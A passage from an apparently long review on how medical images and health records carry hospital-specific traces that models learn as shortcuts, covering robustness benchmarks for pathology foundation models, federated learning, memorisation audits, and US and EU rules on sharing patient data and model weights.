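Health records reveal which hospital they came from through local codes and testing habits. Medical images do too, often through details that no doctor would notice. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays and tumour slides (thin slices of stained tissue that pathologists examine under a microscope).

### How an image reveals its hospital

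*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes how a tumour slide picks up traces of the hospital at every step of its preparation. The laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. Staff then add two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, whose colours depend on the recipe and the staining time. Finally, a scanner turns the slide into a file, and the scanner's calibration, resolution and compression affect the image. The tumours can also differ between hospitals because hospitals treat different patients.

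On chest X-rays, one trace is the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Referral patterns can link such traces to disease. For example, staff use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so signs of a portable machine also predict serious illness.

This can happen even within one hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a neural network correctly identified every time whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York came from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). A local model can therefore also learn to predict pneumonia from where the X-ray was taken.

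### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. They trained models on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect pneumonia, and kept the Indiana images for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Part of this gap probably arose because Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia even when the report mentioned it only as a possibility.

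The table shows the AUROC for each training set and test set.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model's score of 0.931 is misleading because ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the same test. Within each hospital, the pooled model was about as good as the local one.

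Zech and colleagues stress that the pooled model's result dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. That was still higher than the result of either single-source model, so the drop isn't evidence that pooling harmed predictions at a new hospital. Whether pooling helped is also uncertain, because only 39 Indiana images were labelled as pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval was 0.745 to 0.885.

The model had no site indicator, but it could get the same information from the image. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. In NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the source, so cropping out the metal token would not have removed this information.

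A second experiment gives better evidence of a shortcut. The team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
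| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

All four unequal splits made the model look better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. With so few Indiana cases, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all four splits produced one.

### Tumour slides from many hospitals

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of tumour slides and genetic data from more than 140 institutions. Howard and colleagues trained networks to recognise which institution had supplied a slide, for six types of cancer. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across the cancer types. A network that used only clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so most of the information that identified the institution came from the images rather than the recorded mix of patients.

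Training on a medical task does not necessarily weaken the trace. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks with the same structure. Features from the network trained on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while features from the one trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so with over 86% accuracy.

Howard and colleagues then measured how much these traces inflate published results. They trained models to predict 58 patient and tumour characteristics and tested them in two ways. In the usual test, slides from one institution could appear in both the training data and the test data. In the stricter test, all of an institution's slides were in one or the other, as in a leave-one-hospital-out test but with groups of institutions.

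The stricter test lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that had seemed predictable, 20 no longer were. The AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to chance. The AUROC hardly changed for characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue, such as whether a breast tumour was lobular or ductal.

### Testing pathology foundation models

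Developers pretrain pathology foundation models on very large numbers of slide images, usually cut into small patches. The variety of these images might make a model robust to differences in staining and scanners. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from five cancers and five sources.

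For each patch, the robustness index uses the 50 patches with the most similar representations. It is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer divided by the number from the same medical centre, with both counts added up over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier identified the centre from its representations with 99.3% accuracy.

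The team also predicted cancer type from similar patches and examined the errors. By chance alone, 20% of the similar patches behind a wrong prediction would have come from the patient's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the most similar ones did.

PathoROB, a benchmark that researchers from the Berlin institute BIFOLD and the company Aignostics published in June 2026, uses a different robustness index. It counts only neighbours that separate the two influences:

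robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and OS is the number with another diagnosis from the same hospital. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has ten neighbours: five tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B, one normal patch from A and one normal patch from B. Only the three tumour patches from B and the normal patch from A count, so the index is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A score of 1 means that every counted neighbour has the same diagnosis, and 0 means that every counted neighbour comes from the same hospital.

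*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a benchmark covering 34 medical centres. BIFOLD reports that the source hospital could be identified from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently classified a cancerous patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) describes a weakness in the index. A patch with no SO or OS neighbours drops out of the calculation. On Camelyon, one of PathoROB's datasets, only 10–46% of patches counted, and which ones counted depended on the model. Grisi and colleagues instead measured the distance from every patch to its nearest SO and OS patches. By this measure, the hospital mattered at least as much as the diagnosis for 13%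 of patches with Virchow2 and 99% with Hibou-L. Yet both models could distinguish tumour from normal tissue with at least 97% accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

To test how this affects diagnosis, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on datasets in which the diagnosis was increasingly tied to the hospital. Models that scored worse on their measure lost more accuracy. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on data from elsewhere.

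The loss varied in a similar test of four models that represent whole slides of prostate tissue. Averaged over all strengths of the link, their above-chance accuracy fell by 6.5% to 24.5% at the training centres. On outside data, it rose by 4.8% for one model and fell by 8.3% to 12.6% for the others. But one of the four, Prov-GigaPath, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.548 on outside data before the researchers introduced any shortcut, so removing the shortcut would not have made it useful there.

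*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, and compared it with a vote of three ordinary image networks. RETFound's accuracy was 0.07 to 0.10 lower on all three outside datasets. The researchers used its default settings without tuning them, and a vote has an advantage over a single model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well RETFound could perform. It does show that pretraining on medical images doesn't guarantee better transfer.

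*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) applies the same kind of origin check to mammograms that were all prepared identically. However, a dataset does not always come from a single hospital, and *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) cautions against treating labels derived from metadata as true hospital labels.

### Remedies in pooled training

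**Stain correction** estimates how much of each dye is at every point of a slide, then redraws the slide in standard colours. Howard and colleagues found that institutions remained easy to recognise after every method they tried, with an average AUROC above 0.85. Correction still helped somewhat, reducing the share of apparently predictable characteristics that failed the stricter test from 36% to between 18% and 27%. Converting slides to greyscale hid the institution better than most methods, but probably discards medically useful colour.

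**Hospital-specific normalisation layers** make the correction inside the network. All hospitals share the other weights, but each hospital s has its own average μ_s and standard deviation σ_s for every internal feature h:

h′ = (h − μ_s) / σ_s.

If a darker stain raises h on all of a hospital's slides, subtracting the hospital's average h removes the effect. A new hospital can calculate both numbers from unlabelled images.

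The method can also make the same tissue look different at two hospitals when one has more disease. Suppose h is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue at both hospitals, but tumours make up 50% of the patches at hospital A and 10% at hospital B. After normalisation, a normal patch has a value of −1 at A and −0.33 at B, while a tumour patch has a value of 1 at A and 3 at B.

ComBat makes a similar correction to the finished representations of a foundation model, while trying to preserve differences related to the diagnosis. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested it with six models and four datasets, each from two centres. They varied how closely diagnosis and centre were linked in the training data, but kept them unlinked in the test data. ComBat lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups and raised it in the other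 14. The average loss across all 48 was 0.63 percentage points, but the effect ranged from a gain of 7.8 points on one breast-cancer dataset to a loss of 8.5 on another.

Some loss of medical signal is to be expected when correcting for differences between hospitals. If all the malignant slides come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, no calculation can separate the effect of the disease from that of the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* found that combining this kind of correction with stain correction did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

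**Balanced sampling** selects patients so that each hospital has the same disease rate in training. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, this made the AUROC at the training hospitals similar to the AUROC in Indiana. However, the balanced model's AUROC in Indiana was 0.732, compared with 0.815 for the model trained on all the available images at their natural disease rates. The difference is uncertain, but it suggests that discarding most of the data can reduce performance more than the shortcut does. Compton and colleagues saw a similar drop in some of their two-hospital pools.

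**Adversarial training** tries to remove hospital information altogether. A second network tries to identify the hospital from the main network's features, and the main network minimises

error on the diagnosis − λ · error on the hospital.

A larger λ pushes the main network harder to remove information that identifies the hospital. This is risky when disease rates differ between hospitals, because the method can also penalise the signal doctors need. Pneumonia appears in 34% of Mount Sinai's images and 1% of NIH's, so any feature that reveals pneumonia also helps identify the hospital.

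### Remedies for foundation models

A task head fitted at one hospital cannot use the hospital's trace to predict disease if every training image carries the same trace. It can still learn differences between departments or scanners, as at Mount Sinai, and the hospital may later replace a scanner. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites work in which rescanning the same slides on another machine left the AUROC largely stable but shifted the predicted probabilities. A fixed threshold would then catch more or fewer cancers, so the hospital should recheck calibration after any change of equipment.

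Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, made task models more stable without changing the foundation model. They trained the task models on slides that had been scanned on several scanners. They added one penalty for when the same piece of tissue had different internal features on different scanners, and another for when the final predictions differed.

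The researchers tested models that predict survival in bowel cancer on two tissue sections from each of 2,875 patients. One section was prepared in the UK and the other in Norway, where the team scanned it on five machines. With ordinary training, the models gave two versions of the same patient's slide the same classification 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the foundation model. With the penalties, agreement exceeded 93% for six of the eight foundation models.

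Accuracy usually improved as well. For predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUROC with Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But very heavy penalties reduced accuracy, and the best penalty weight varied from 7.5 to 150 between models and tasks. A hospital would need separate tuning data to choose one.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the traces in the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method called SPECTRA:

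1. Take a public set of images that show the same tissue with 13 staining protocols and seven scanners.
2. Give the model a patch with one combination of stain and scanner, and 900 patches with another combination.
3. Train it to find the patch from the same spot. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the match.
4. Update only low-rank adapters, which amount to less than 5% of the weights, and merge them into the model.

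SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, from between 0.47 and 0.86 to between 0.84 and 0.91. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The models lost little medical signal. On TCGA, the share of neighbours with the same diagnosis fell by 0.01 to 0.03, while balanced accuracy over PathoROB's three datasets changed by no more than 0.005. Calibration got worse for several models in a separate benchmark.

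In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. They report no trade-off with performance, which is true of the overall scores, but calibration error rose for five of the ten models, and simple classifiers trained on the representations did slightly worse for four. The team works at the company Waiv and had not published the details of its fine-tuning method by September 2026. SPECTRA's code is public, so hospitals can check and repeat that method.

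Neither study directly shows that a hospital new to the model will get better diagnoses. A higher index makes this more likely, but confirming it requires measuring accuracy on slides from outside hospitals.

### Which lessons apply to health records

Leave-one-hospital-out tests, within-hospital AUROCs and classifiers trained to identify the hospital can be applied to records almost unchanged, and they are as useful there as for images.

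These remedies are harder to apply to patient records. A laboratory can scan one slide on seven machines, so that any difference between the images is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the same admission cannot be repeated at seven hospitals. The closest equivalent for records is to describe the same events with two sets of names, as in PORTER's test at SickKids. Training on such pairs could make a model less sensitive to local codes, but not to local decisions about whom to test or treat.

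Those decisions often carry medical information, unlike the colour of a stain. Pike found that the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions when the training data came from many hospitals, and removing everything that identifies a hospital would remove much of that benefit. The hospital can also affect the outcome itself. Unlike a tumour's malignancy, admission to intensive care depends partly on local policy. For such outcomes, a model may need the hospital's identity to predict the risk correctly.

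## What patient data, labels and model weights may move between hospitals

A pooled model can learn from a hospital's records only if the hospital may lawfully share them. A hospital can adapt a foundation model without sharing its records, because the developer sends it the weights. But the developer needed patient records to train those weights, and the weights may retain some of what those records contained.

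### What leaves the hospital

| Arrangement | What leaves the hospital | What arrives | Where local outcomes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pooling | Patient records with their outcomes | The finished model | To the coordinating centre |
| Federated averaging | Model weights or updates, in every round | The averaged weights, in every round | They stay inside |
| Foundation model with local adaptation | Nothing | Pretrained weights, vocabulary and software | They stay inside |
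| Finished pooled model | Nothing | The model | They stay inside, if the hospital recalibrates at all |

Federated stacking falls between the first two rows because the hospitals in Cao and colleagues' study would send out their models, along with predictions and outcomes for some of their patients.

Patient data can stay in the hospital if it runs the model on its own computers. If a vendor hosts the model, patient data leave the hospital every time a doctor asks for a prediction.

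It also applies only to hospitals that receive a model, not to those that supplied the records used to train it. Stanford could pretrain its model on its own patients' records without sending the records to another organisation. ICareFM and EHR-FM were pretrained on records from several countries, so their developers faced the same legal questions as a pooled project. A hospital should ask what authority a developer had to use the pretraining records, because permission for research at one university may not cover a commercial product.

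### Pooling records in the United States

US hospitals share records under the privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). As of July 2026, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* allows three ways of sharing data that could suit a pooled model.

| Route | Dates | Places | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
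| Safe Harbor de-identification | Year only | State, and usually the first three digits of the ZIP code | The hospital knows of no way to identify a patient from the data |
| Expert determination | Whatever the expert finds safe | Whatever the expert finds safe | The expert documents that the risk of identification is very small |
| Limited data set | Full dates | Town, state and full ZIP code | A data use agreement, for research, public health or health care operations |

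Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates. It suits the antibiotic task badly because the models need the number of days since a patient's last antibiotic or resistant infection as an input. A hospital would have to calculate these intervals before removing the dates.

A hospital may add a code that links one patient's records. Analysts need this code to keep all of a patient's cultures together in either the training set or the test set. Under the de-identification rules, the hospital may not derive the code from information about the patient, so it could not use a scrambled medical record number.

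A limited data set keeps the dates but still counts as protected health information, so sharing it requires a data use agreement. The agreement must state who may receive the data and for what purposes. The recipient must protect the data, report any use outside the agreement, hold its agents to the same terms, and promise not to identify or contact patients. De-identified data need no such agreement, according to a Mondaq article on US health department guidance.

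HIPAA also requires hospitals to limit most disclosures of protected health information to the minimum needed for their purpose, and to specifically justify releasing an entire medical record. Sharing the 610 columns of ARMD-Predict is easier to justify under this rule than sharing the complete patient histories used to train foundation models.

Cao and colleagues used heart-surgery data that hospitals had shared as limited data sets. The data belong to the Multicenter Perioperative Outcomes Group (MPOG), a research network with hospitals in 23 states. MPOG's coordinating centre has ethics approval for the central database, and each hospital obtains its own approval to prepare and send a limited data set, along with a waiver of patient consent. Anyone who wants to reuse the data must apply in writing, work in a secure enclave, and have a purpose that the members' existing agreements allow.

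These precautions are reasonable, because removing names does not make records anonymous. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers compared a Washington State hospital dataset without names with news stories about people in hospital. For 35 of 81 stories, they identified the exact patient from details such as ZIP code, diagnosis and admission date, all of which a limited data set can contain.

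### Pooling records in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital needs a legal basis for using personal data and a further exception for health data. For a pooled model, the exception is usually explicit consent or scientific research. The research exception depends on EU or national law, so a cross-border pool may need a different justification in each country.

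A hospital that replaces names in its records with codes but keeps the key is still bound by the GDPR for those records. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same records might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A separate plan to amend the GDPR was still a proposal in June 2026, when member states' representatives received a note with the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

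The GDPR also applies when records stay at the hospital. A hospital that fine-tunes a foundation model or takes part in federated learning is using its patients' data for a new purpose and needs a legal basis for doing so. Keeping the records on site only removes the need to justify sharing them.

The European Health Data Space will add a more uniform route to patient data. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, researchers and companies will apply to a national health data access body for a permit, then work in a secure processing environment from which they cannot download personal data. They will receive pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, only if anonymised data are not enough for their purpose. Patients can opt out, with some exceptions for important public interests.

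Hospitals can't yet rely on the European Health Data Space regulation to reuse patient data. It took effect in March 2025, but its rules on reuse apply from March 2029 for ordinary health records and from March 2031 for genomic data. Some preparatory provisions, including the permit templates and the requirements for secure environments, start on 26 March 2027 (Kennedys, *The European Health Data Space is in force*).

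The ban on downloading personal data also keeps a trained model's weights inside the secure environment if they contain personal data. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to obtain training data from it, either by direct extraction or through queries. The opinion also advises organisations that deploy somebody else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. A European hospital therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to ask where a foundation model's training records came from.

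### How de-identification limits testing

MIMIC shifts all of a patient's dates by one random amount, chosen separately for each patient. The intervals between a patient's dates stay correct, but the order of different patients is lost, so a patient from 2012 may appear to come 40 years after a patient from 2019.

Analysts therefore can't train a model on patients admitted before a given date and test it on those admitted later. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* split the records of two Chicago health systems by admission time but had to split MIMIC at random. The random split is an easier test than the splits by time, so results from the three sites aren't directly comparable.

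Mass General Brigham also shifted its dates separately for each patient, so ARMD-Predict's test on later cultures could not include it, and we don't know whether the AUROC would have fallen there too. MIMIC-IV, the later version of MIMIC, does give the three-year period in which each patient first came to the hospital, which allows a rough split into earlier and later patients.

Shifted dates also rule out some useful inputs. The previous month's resistance rate on a patient's ward might improve an antibiotic model, but analysts can calculate it only if they know the true order of different patients' cultures. The hospital could add this rate to the data before shifting the dates.

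A patient who visits two hospitals in the same pool gets a different code at each, so the same person can be in the training data from one and the test data from the other. This makes the model's test results look slightly better than they should, particularly if the hospitals are close together.

Some datasets also withhold the hospital's identity. Safe Harbor doesn't list hospital names among its identifiers, but a name usually reveals the area where a patient was treated, and the rule requires removing most places smaller than a state. Hospitals may also fear that readers will treat a hospital's offset in a model as a measure of its quality. The eICU database gives each hospital an arbitrary number and lists its region, size band and teaching status.

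Labeling each hospital with an arbitrary number is enough to train a model with a site indicator and to run a leave-one-hospital-out test. But with only a number, a new hospital can't use outside knowledge, such as a published antibiogram, to find its closest match in the pool, and analysts can't ask a hospital's staff why its records look odd. More detailed descriptors would help with both, but a few of them together can identify a hospital.

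### Federated averaging, step by step

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the standard method for training a model without pooling the records. The hospitals first agree on a common format, and then:

1. A central server sends the same starting weights to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a set time.
3. Each hospital returns its new weights to the server.
4. The server averages them, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more training examples, and sends the result back for the next round.

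If hospital k has n_k training examples out of N in total and returns the weights w_k, the new shared weights are

w = Σ (n_k / N) · w_k, summed over the hospitals.

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, the University of Chicago accounted for 18% of the hospital stays, Northwestern for 54% and MIMIC for 28%. Suppose training moves one model weight to 0.10 at Chicago, 0.20 at Northwestern and 0.40 in MIMIC. Averaging these values in proportion to stays gives 0.24, and all three start the next round from there.

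The model had 76.9 million weights, so each hospital would send about 300 megabytes per round at 32-bit precision. Mean AUROC rose from 0.767 with one round to 0.779 with five and 0.781 with ten, and did not improve further with 50. Each hospital can then fit its own task head, so outcome labels do not have to leave the hospital.

When hospitals differ, their copies of the model drift apart during local training, and the averaged model may not suit any of them. Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, tried two remedies at two Florida hospitals. FedProx penalizes each copy for moving far from the shared weights. SCAFFOLD corrects each hospital's updates for the drift but requires more computing and communication. Both methods performed similarly to plain averaging, with SCAFFOLD slightly ahead overall.

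In the same study, each hospital standardised its own data. Like normalising images separately at each hospital, this can remove differences in measurement but also hide real differences between patients.

### What federated averaging does not protect

The updates are calculated from patient records, so they can reveal information about patients to whoever runs the server. Ren and colleagues mention potential security weaknesses in FedAvg. Encryption methods known as secure aggregation can restrict the server's access to only the combined update. The finished model can still retain information about patients, just as a centrally trained one can.

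Differential privacy addresses that risk by adding random noise during training. It limits how much any one patient's record can change the result. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient, and any set of possible results S, the training method M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient was in the training data. If ε is ln 3 and δ is negligible, studying the model can raise that to at most 75%. If ε is 0.1, the maximum is 52.5%. Zhumagambetov and colleagues warn that the noise can make training unstable and the results less useful, and expect it to add little privacy for the models they tested.

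Federated averaging also makes mistakes in the data harder to find. No analyst sees all the records, so each hospital has to run its own checks for faults such as Stanford's same-day prescriptions. A hospital that swaps two columns will send back faulty weights, and the people running the server cannot inspect the records to find out why.

### How much the models remember

When a model predicts that a patient has depression, it may have memorized that patient's data during training, or it may be inferring the diagnosis from the rest of the record, as a doctor might. A good audit compares the model's predictions for patients in the training data with its predictions for similar patients who were not, because only the difference between the groups is evidence of memorization.

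In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) describe a November 2026 audit of models trained on the records of 228,508 MIMIC patients. In one test, they gave the model just enough of a patient's history to single that patient out and counted how often its continuations included a depression diagnosis. In another, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model on these records. Because the label is unrelated to the patient's health, the model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

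| Test | Patients in the training data | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations with a depression diagnosis, patients who have it | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| The same, patients who do not have it | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| AUROC for the random label | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| AUROC for the random label, model trained on only 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The model produced the diagnosis more often for patients who had depression, but no more often for training patients than for others, which suggests that it inferred the diagnosis rather than memorized it. It had slightly memorized the random labels, but it reproduced them only when given a long stretch of the patient's record, and anyone who already has that record has less left to learn. In a third test, the model predicted the next 100 events in a record, and its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for others.

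The depression result is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompts were short and the diagnosis often comes late in a record, so the model may have stopped before reaching it.

The last row comes from a model that the team overtrained on purpose to check that the audit could detect memorization. A hospital that adapts a model by retraining all its weights over many passes through a thousand patients' data is closer to this case than to the main one. Its adapted weights may therefore be more sensitive than the original foundation model's.

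*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) audited EHRMamba2, another model trained on MIMIC. Given only a patient's age, the model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations. Given the first 50 codes of the record, it passed that threshold for mental-health conditions in 202 patients, and the prediction was correct for 72% of them. However, these figures include diagnoses that the model inferred from the information it was given rather than memorized. The team was concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Falls are a common consequence of drinking, so even this prediction may not come from memorization.

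The team also tried to predict the sensitive diagnoses from the model's patient representations. The AUROC was about 0.5, which they count as a pass. But the same model's continuations predicted these diagnoses with an AUROC above 0.7, so the representations probably held information that the test did not detect. A test for whether a patient had been in the training data showed no significant difference between 10,000 training patients and others.

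*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues that average measures of privacy risk can hide a few patients whose data a model has memorized. People with rare diagnoses are the most likely to be among them. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) therefore recommends counting how many training patients an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging very few other people. It connects this measure to the GDPR, under which a means of identification matters only if somebody is "reasonably likely" to use it.

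Hospitals can also share artificial patient records generated by a model. Zhumagambetov and colleagues tested four such models on intensive-care data from MIMIC. When the training set was large enough, established methods failed to identify whose data it contained, even with eICU records as additional data.

Models trained on doctors' notes are much riskier. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale to diagnose disease. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from these records. The researchers also read 200 outputs themselves and found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships. Notes contain names and long unique phrases, while the coded records in the other audits had already been stripped of direct identifiers.

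Li and colleagues also found that up to 87% of what a model had memorised during continued pretraining survived later fine-tuning, so a hospital can't count on fine-tuning to erase it.

### Licences for model weights

Model weights may retain information about patients, so data providers often restrict the weights too. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, tells researchers to treat models trained on MIMIC as sensitive and to share them only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data. A hospital that wants a MIMIC-trained foundation model may therefore need staff with approved access. The agreement was written for research, so it may not cover routine care.

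Stanford offers the weights of CLMBR-T-base for non-commercial use to people who accept its terms. Those terms were enough for the research in Toronto, Boston and Pavia. A company could not build a product on the weights without separate permission, and a hospital that charges for care should confirm whether its use is commercial.

A hospital needs to decide separately whether to share its adapted version of a foundation model, because the original licence may forbid it and the hospital's privacy duties apply to whatever the model learned from local patients. For coded records, a task head on a frozen model is probably the safest part to share because it has few parameters. The recipient would still need its own licence for the foundation model.

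### Changing an approved model at each hospital

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate prediction software as a medical device. Some software falls outside the definition of a device, for example if it supports a clinician's decision, lets the clinician check the reasons for its advice, and doesn't analyse images or signals. The maker of a regulated device normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

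A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get approval for certain changes in advance. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the maker uses the plan to describe the changes, explain how it will carry out and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker must also specify whether a change will be the same at every site or differ between sites. The device must keep its intended use.

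This suits recalibration well. A plan for an antibiotic model might allow a new intercept at any hospital with 100 resistant results if calibration improves on later patients. Full fine-tuning is harder to plan for because every weight can change and a small hospital may have too few outcomes to detect a bad version.

In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from an independent assessor (a notified body). Anyone who alters a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. But a hospital can make a device for its own use without a notified body's approval. The device must meet the general safety requirements, and the hospital must have a quality management system and explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital may not produce the device on an industrial scale or transfer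 it to another legal entity.

The ban on transfers favours local adaptation, because ten independent hospitals could each build an in-house version from the same research weights, but one of them could not build a pooled model in-house and give it to the other nine for use in care. These conditions may change, because the European Commission's *2025 Annual Progress Report on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025) announced plans to propose new device rules.

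The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as data governance, human oversight and record-keeping. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. An in-house model may therefore not be high-risk, although the Act separately lists emergency triage software as high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026. The original Act applied the high-risk duties to triage software from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. The Commission's proposal for the amendment delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 at the latest for triage software and 2 August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. Hospitals should confirm both dates in the adopted regulation before planning around them. The amendment also leaves less room for dispute over what a safety component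 is. Under the new definition, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a part qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

The Act has a provision similar to the FDA's change plans. If a provider describes future changes in the first assessment, making them later does not count as a substantial modification. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system on its own initiative becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

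### Who answers for which version

The EU rules lead to a fairly clear division:

| Version in use | Who answers for the model | What else the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer's frozen pooled model | The manufacturer | Supply correct inputs, follow the instructions, report faults |
| A version adapted under the manufacturer's approved plan | The manufacturer | Supply the local data and tests that the plan requires |
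| A version the hospital retrained on its own initiative | The hospital | Test, document and monitor it as a manufacturer would |
| A research model without approval | The hospital that uses it in care | The same |

The division is less settled in the US, which has no exact counterpart to the in-house exemption for hospitals. US manufacturers are responsible for the changes in their plans, and a hospital that goes beyond a manufacturer's plan cannot rely on that manufacturer's authorisation.

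New EU product liability rules let injured patients seek compensation for harm caused by software that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a patient harmed by a free research model may have a claim only against the hospital or its doctors, under national law.

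With a frozen pooled model, one manufacturer can investigate a fault once and correct it for every hospital. If ten hospitals have each retrained their own version, the supplier of the foundation model may not know which versions exist. To tell whether a fault came with the model or arose during adaptation, each hospital needs a record of the original weights, the local data and the test results for every version.

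## Comparing the two approaches on equal terms

No published study appears to have tested a pooled model with a site indicator against a locally adapted foundation model on the same patients at the same hospitals. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues compared pooling with and without an indicator, but did not include a foundation model. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* compared pooled and single-dataset training, but its pooled model had no parts specific to any one dataset.

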